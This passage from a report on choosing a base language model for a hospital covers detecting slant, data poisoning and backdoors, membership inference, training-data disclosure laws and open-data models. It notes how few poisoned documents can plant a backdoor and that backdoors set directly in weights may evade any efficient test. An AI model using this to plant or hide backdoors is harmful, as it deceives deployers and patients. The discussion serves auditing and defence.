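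To test for slant, the hospital could compare two unrelated models without trusting either. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained a network called a crosscoder to describe the internal activity of two models with one set of features, some of which it could use for only one of the models. When they compared Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, they found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. They had not set it up to look for politics. Strengthening or weakening the Communist Party feature increased or decreased Qwen's censorship, which suggests that the feature affected its answers.

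In tests on artificial data, this type of crosscoder found more of the true differences than the standard type but usually produced more false positives. It also shows only where two models differ. If both learned the same stereotype from the web, the stereotype would appear as a shared feature, and an auditor would have no reason to notice it.

| Method | What testers need besides the suspect | What it could find in a suspect base model |
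|---|---|---|
| Topic crawler | Nothing | Topics the model refuses |
| Auditing agent | Another model to run the agent | Many kinds of tendency, but unreliably |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner | Nothing | Fixed triggers whose training text the model memorised |
| Crosscoder | Any different model | Tendencies the other model lacks |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | A clean model, possibly from another family | Unusual behaviour on particular subjects |
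| Weight comparison | The trusted base model | Nothing inherited |

Activation-matched fine-tuning falls between the extremes because it needs a clean model, but not necessarily the suspect model's own base. But the more the two models differ for ordinary reasons, the harder the result is to interpret.

Even a perfect set of weights to compare with would not guarantee that a backdoor is detected. Khilar summarises proofs that, in some kinds of neural network, someone who sets the weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find. An outsider who can only add text to the training data has much less control, and some argue that a backdoor planted this way must leave recoverable traces. The hospital therefore has a better chance of detecting a backdoor planted through web pages than sabotage by a skilled developer.

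### Working out what a model has read

If the developer won't disclose the training data, testers can try to infer it from the model. One method, membership inference, tests whether a particular document was in the training data, usually by checking whether the model predicts the text unusually well. This is difficult because some texts are easy to predict whether or not the model was trained on them.

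Early results on detecting whether a model had seen a document looked better than they were. A popular benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as documents the model had seen and articles from after 2023 as ones it had not. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple classifier that identified 94.7% of the older articles while wrongly flagging 5% of the newer ones. The classifier only counted words and never used the language model, so it had learned to tell old articles from new.

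Wang and colleagues built a fairer test from models whose developers had published the training data and its order. They took copies saved partway through training and tested whether six published methods could distinguish text already used in training from text that would be used later, both from the same shuffled collection. On Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the methods scored between 0.487 and 0.513, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and none was significantly better than chance.

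Stronger methods compare the suspect model with a reference model that was not trained on the document. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, tested how much this can help by repeating the 50-billion-token midtraining of OLMo 2 1B with some documents replaced. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and inserted one from each pair at random. The original model from the Allen Institute for AI served as an almost perfect reference, because it was trained on the same data in the same order apart from the replacements.

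When the new model was trained once on previously unseen documents, the best method for identifying them without a reference scored 0.566. Using the original model as a reference raised the score to 0.767. However, when the test was set to wrongly flag 1% of documents the model had not been trained on, it identified only 3.8% of those it had. At that setting, if an auditor checked 100,000 documents, of which 200 were in the training data, the test would correctly identify about eight and wrongly flag nearly 1,000.

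The same weak evidence becomes useful when testers combine it across many documents. With the near-perfect reference, testers needed 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had been trained on a collection. They needed 14 pairs with a reference trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 with the published copy from before midtraining. After the full post-training recipe, 89% of the average effect remained.

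These results depend on having comparable documents that the model was definitely not trained on. Adding many scientific papers to the training data also made other papers from the same website more predictable, by almost twice as much as training on a particular paper once did for that paper. Without matched papers for comparison, an auditor could easily conclude that a model was trained on a collection when it was only trained on similar work.

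The hospital doesn't have a near-copy of its base model trained without the suspect documents, or the training data needed to make one, so it can't reliably establish whether the model was trained on a particular article. Repetition makes detection easier. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, the test detected 79% of the papers the model had been trained on eight times. Repetition may also partly explain why the exact completion of phrases from state media worked as evidence, since such phrases appear on many websites.

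The uncertainty also affects the hospital's own tests. If the testers take cases from published medical examinations, the answers may already be in the model's training data, and membership inference probably won't detect this. They should write new cases and keep them off the web so they can reuse them on the next model.

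## What developers must disclose about training data, and how to choose a base model

The European Union and California now both require developers to publish a summary of their training data, but not the data itself. The summaries would reveal few of the problems that undisclosed data can hide, and the hospital can't test a base model for every such problem.

### The European Union's summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model on the European market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. The duty began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market when the duty began, according to datos.gob.es (2025), the Spanish government's open data site,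 so an older base model may not have a summary yet.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format, which the Commission calls a "common minimal baseline". According to CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data*, the summary covers the types and amounts of data, the public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites and user data used, any synthetic data, and the steps taken to remove illegal content. The summary must cover every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning, but the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that developers may describe some datasets "in a general manner". Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticizes the template for accepting broad ranges where exact figures on size and composition would be more useful.

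A good summary could still help the hospital. If it listed the models that wrote the synthetic data, the doctors could avoid using a model from the same family to draft their own examples. If it showed that very little of the text was Polish, the testers would know to concentrate on Polish.

It would be much less useful for finding slant or planted behaviour. Even a complete list of websites would miss most of the state-scripted text that Waight and colleagues found in an open corpus, because most of the copies were not on known government or news sites. The 250 documents that can create a simple backdoor could be on any ordinary website. Stereotypes come from so much of the web that a buyer would learn almost nothing about them from a list of sources.

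Many developers were also slow to publish. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) reports that an exhaustive search had found only five summaries by 12 January. When enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin had assessed 39 and counted 20 as missing. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that OpenAI had published a summary for GPT 5.6 Luna but not for GPT 5.6 Sol, and that no summary mentioned the data sources at issue in lawsuits over AI training. AIAL has now found 80 summaries, but its *GPAI Training Transparency* still describes many problems with vague and incomplete information.

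### When fine-tuning creates a duty to disclose

The hospital would almost certainly not have to publish its own summary. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, an organisation that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Even then, its duties cover only the modification, so its summary would describe the data it added and cite the base model.

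A fine-tuner often can't know how much computation the original took. In that case, the law firm Freshfields explains, the threshold is a third of 10²³ arithmetic operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. A common estimate of training computation is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 27 billion parameters once on the hospital's 10 million tokens would take about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. The lower threshold is 20,000 times as high. By the same estimate, one pass through the data that Nous Research used to remove official Chinese messaging from Qwen would take about 1/4,000 of the operations needed to reach that threshold.

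The rule spares small organisations a lot of paperwork, but it doesn't measure what matters for bias. Training on a few million tokens can change a model's answers about a country or a drug, and the rule doesn't require whoever does this to describe the change. It also does little about products whose developers don't disclose the underlying model, a problem the China Media Project has raised.

### California's AB 2013

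California's law has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers of generative AI that is publicly available to Californians. It requires them to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that addresses twelve topics (statute quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic described the data in broad terms and gave no details of particular datasets. Such broad descriptions would not help the hospital find any of the hidden problems, but the hospital might be able to rule out a model whose developer admits to using a type of data it objects to.

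Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block this disclosure law, arguing among other things that information about its data is a trade secret. On 4 March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues (PPC Land). According to the law firm Jones Walker, the judge found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and did not rule that the law is constitutional. xAI appealed. In the summer, CAIDP wrote in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that it expected the appeal court's opinion later in the year.

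### What companies disclose in practice

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their main models. Twelve are about how the company acquired its data, and five are about the data's properties: its size, languages and subject areas, whether any outside party has access to it, and whether someone else could reproduce it. The table shows the scores of the five companies with open-weight models.

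| Company and model | Data acquisition | Data properties |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 92% | 0% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 33% | 20% |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 17% | 20% |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 17% | 20% |
| Average of all 13 companies | 31% | 15% |

Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek earned their 20% by disclosing only the size of the dataset. Eight of the 13 companies scored zero on data properties. No company reported how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to advertise its model. The hospital's testers would need to know this before relying on published medical examinations.

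Companies' average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. The researchers also replaced 55 of the questions and made others stricter, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that companies became that much more secretive. Perhaps more importantly, IBM answered every question about how it acquired its data and what the data contains, so technical difficulty doesn't explain why other commercial developers didn't.

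Disclosure has not obviously improved since. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases in August and found that none came with the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. DeepSeek's report on V4 gives the number of tokens, but a buyer can't inspect the text. Nous Research published all the examples it used to train Arete-27B, but the model is based on Qwen and still contains whatever Qwen learned from Alibaba's undisclosed data. By contrast, the developers of Apertus, a Swiss model released in July 2026, disclosed the data and code for the base model too.

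### Open-data models

Olmo 3 and Apertus are the two main realistic options for an organisation that wants a language model family with public training data. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) develops Olmo 3. According to InfoQ (2025), its main corpus, Dolma 3, has 9.3 trillion tokens; pretraining used 5.9 trillion. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre develop Apertus, whose largest version has 70 billion parameters. About 40% of Apertus's training data is not in English.

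Olmo 3 and Apertus both trail the best open-weight models, by margins that depend on the task. Ai2 (2025) called Olmo 3's reasoning model competitive with Qwen 3, but Alibaba has since reached Qwen3.8. Apertus 1.5 added support for images and audio and improved reasoning. Ibrahim (2026) reports in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that the original 70-billion-parameter model remains well behind others of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at its launch. Mozilla puts the best open-weight models only about four months behind the best closed ones.

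Apertus does better at translation. The canton of Ticino is adopting it for administrative documents, partly because its migration office handles personal papers in many languages. But Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, has not used it for clients, and found that Apertus 1.5 still lags on faithfulness, which is how far the available sources support every part of an answer. Ibrahim also quotes a developer at AI Singapore who attributes some of the performance gap to openness, because a developer who must publish everything can't use some kinds of data.

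### What public data makes possible

Anyone with the corpus can search it. The hospital could check whether the name or product code of any drug it prescribes appears in strange, repetitive documents. It could also search for the exam questions it planned to test the model with. It can't do either search for Qwen or DeepSeek because it doesn't have their training data.

Ai2's OlmoTrace links a model's output to training documents that contain the same phrases, but these may not be where the model learned the idea. When the software developer Willison asked Olmo 3 about himself, it wrongly answered that he worked at Anthropic, and none of the documents OlmoTrace highlighted were related to him. The tool should work better for memorised slogans than for a stereotype learned from millions of scattered sentences.

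The strongest test of whether a source caused a tendency is to train the model again without it. Banaei and colleagues could repeat OLMo's midtraining with different documents only because Ai2 had published the data and its order. Midtraining for Olmo 3 used less than 2% as many tokens as pretraining, so testing a source that appears only in that stage is relatively cheap. Testing one that appears throughout pretraining means paying for most of the original training again. The hospital couldn't afford that, but it could benefit from the results if a university ran the test.

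### Nobody can read the corpus

Publishing trillions of tokens doesn't mean anyone knows what is in them. One person reading 250 words a minute without breaks would need about 34,000 years to read Olmo 3's pretraining data. Souly and colleagues put a backdoor in their largest model with an amount of poisoned text that would make up one in 14 million tokens of that data.

Random sampling finds material that is common in a corpus. If 1.64% of the Chinese documents in a corpus repeated state media, as Waight and colleagues found in theirs, a sample of 3,000 Chinese documents would contain about 49 of them. The same sample would almost certainly contain none of 250 poisoned documents. Finding those requires a clue, such as a suspicious phrase that a scanner has extracted from the model. Public data is then very useful, because a search for the phrase can show whether it came from the corpus and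 what else the model learned from the documents that contain it.

Knowing the training data also doesn't remove its biases. When journalists asked Apertus to imagine a cleaner with three children who loves cooking, it described a Puerto Rican woman called Maria Rodriguez. When they asked for an engineer who plays video games, it described a man from Zurich. Swissinfo's *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* gives only a few examples, so it can't show how often this happens or whether other models are worse. One of the developers said they had filtered the data before training but had not specifically addressed gender in the first version.

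Even an organisation's own examples are hard to check. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) built a public set of about 534,000 medical training examples. A clinician who reviewed 60 items from an early version rejected a sixth of them. The team improved the process, but two AI judges still flagged about a tenth of a sample from the final set, and when tested, the judges caught only three of six factual errors. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose training data is undisclosed, generated the answers, so even this public dataset could pass on tendencies from that data.

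### The hospital's choice

*MeditronFO* is also the best available evidence on what the hospital would give up by choosing an open-data model. It compares several base models, all fine-tuned on one set of medical examples, with MedGemma, Google's medical version of Gemma 3.

| Model | Base model's training data | Average on five medical benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B, before medical training | Public | 48.35% |
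| Apertus 70B, after medical training | Public | 54.56% |
| Gemma 3 27B, after the same training | Undisclosed | 58.65% |
| MedGemma 27B | Undisclosed | 63.75% |

Medical training closed 40% of the gap between Apertus and MedGemma. After training on the same medical data, Apertus was still about four points behind Gemma 3, although it has more than twice as many parameters and so costs more to run. The other five points of the remaining gap presumably reflect Google's own medical training. When three AI judges compared answers to difficult cases written by clinicians, Apertus had a win rate of 35.8% against MedGemma, with ties counted as half a win. The study used the first version of Apertus, so version 1.5 might do better, but newer open-weight models would probably outperform MedGemma too.

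Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues say that their models are not for clinical use, and benchmark scores don't translate directly into errors on a ward. The hospital should therefore use its own cases to measure the difference in accuracy between the two models. If the open-data model is wrong 2 percentage points more often, it would make 4,000 extra errors in 200,000 uses a year. If the stronger model showed no failures on 3,000 random prompts, it would probably have at most 200 failures a year of the kind the testers looked for. Those hidden failures would have to be at least 20 times as harmful as ordinary errors to outweigh the difference in accuracy.

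A planted preference for one drug would affect the same patients repeatedly, and staff might notice it less readily than a plain mistake. The test also can't show how common failures are if the testers couldn't recognise them. But the open-data model has hidden tendencies too, so the hospital should count in its favour only the risk that public data would let the hospital find and remove. Public data would help very little with stereotypes, and the hospital will learn more about them from the 500 pairs than from the corpus. It would help more with rare triggers, provided someone searches the data.

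On this evidence, the stronger model is the better choice for urgent referrals, where accuracy matters most and the testers can measure the bias they fear. The hospital could use Apertus to translate letters if it does well in Polish, since a small loss of reasoning ability would matter less there. The choice is harder for discharge letters, which need little mathematics but must stay faithful to the notes, and Liip found Apertus weak at this.

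If the two models are about equally accurate when tested on a task, the hospital should choose the one with public data. IBM's Granite might be a compromise, because IBM answers the index's questions about its data even though it is a commercial developer. The hospital would still have to test Granite's medical ability in the same way.

An open-data model can be useful even if the hospital doesn't deploy it. The testers could run the same cases through both models and have doctors review the ones where the answers differ. If the stronger model keeps recommending a drug that the other rarely mentions, they can ask its developer why. Like the crosscoder, this comparison will miss any bias that the two models share.
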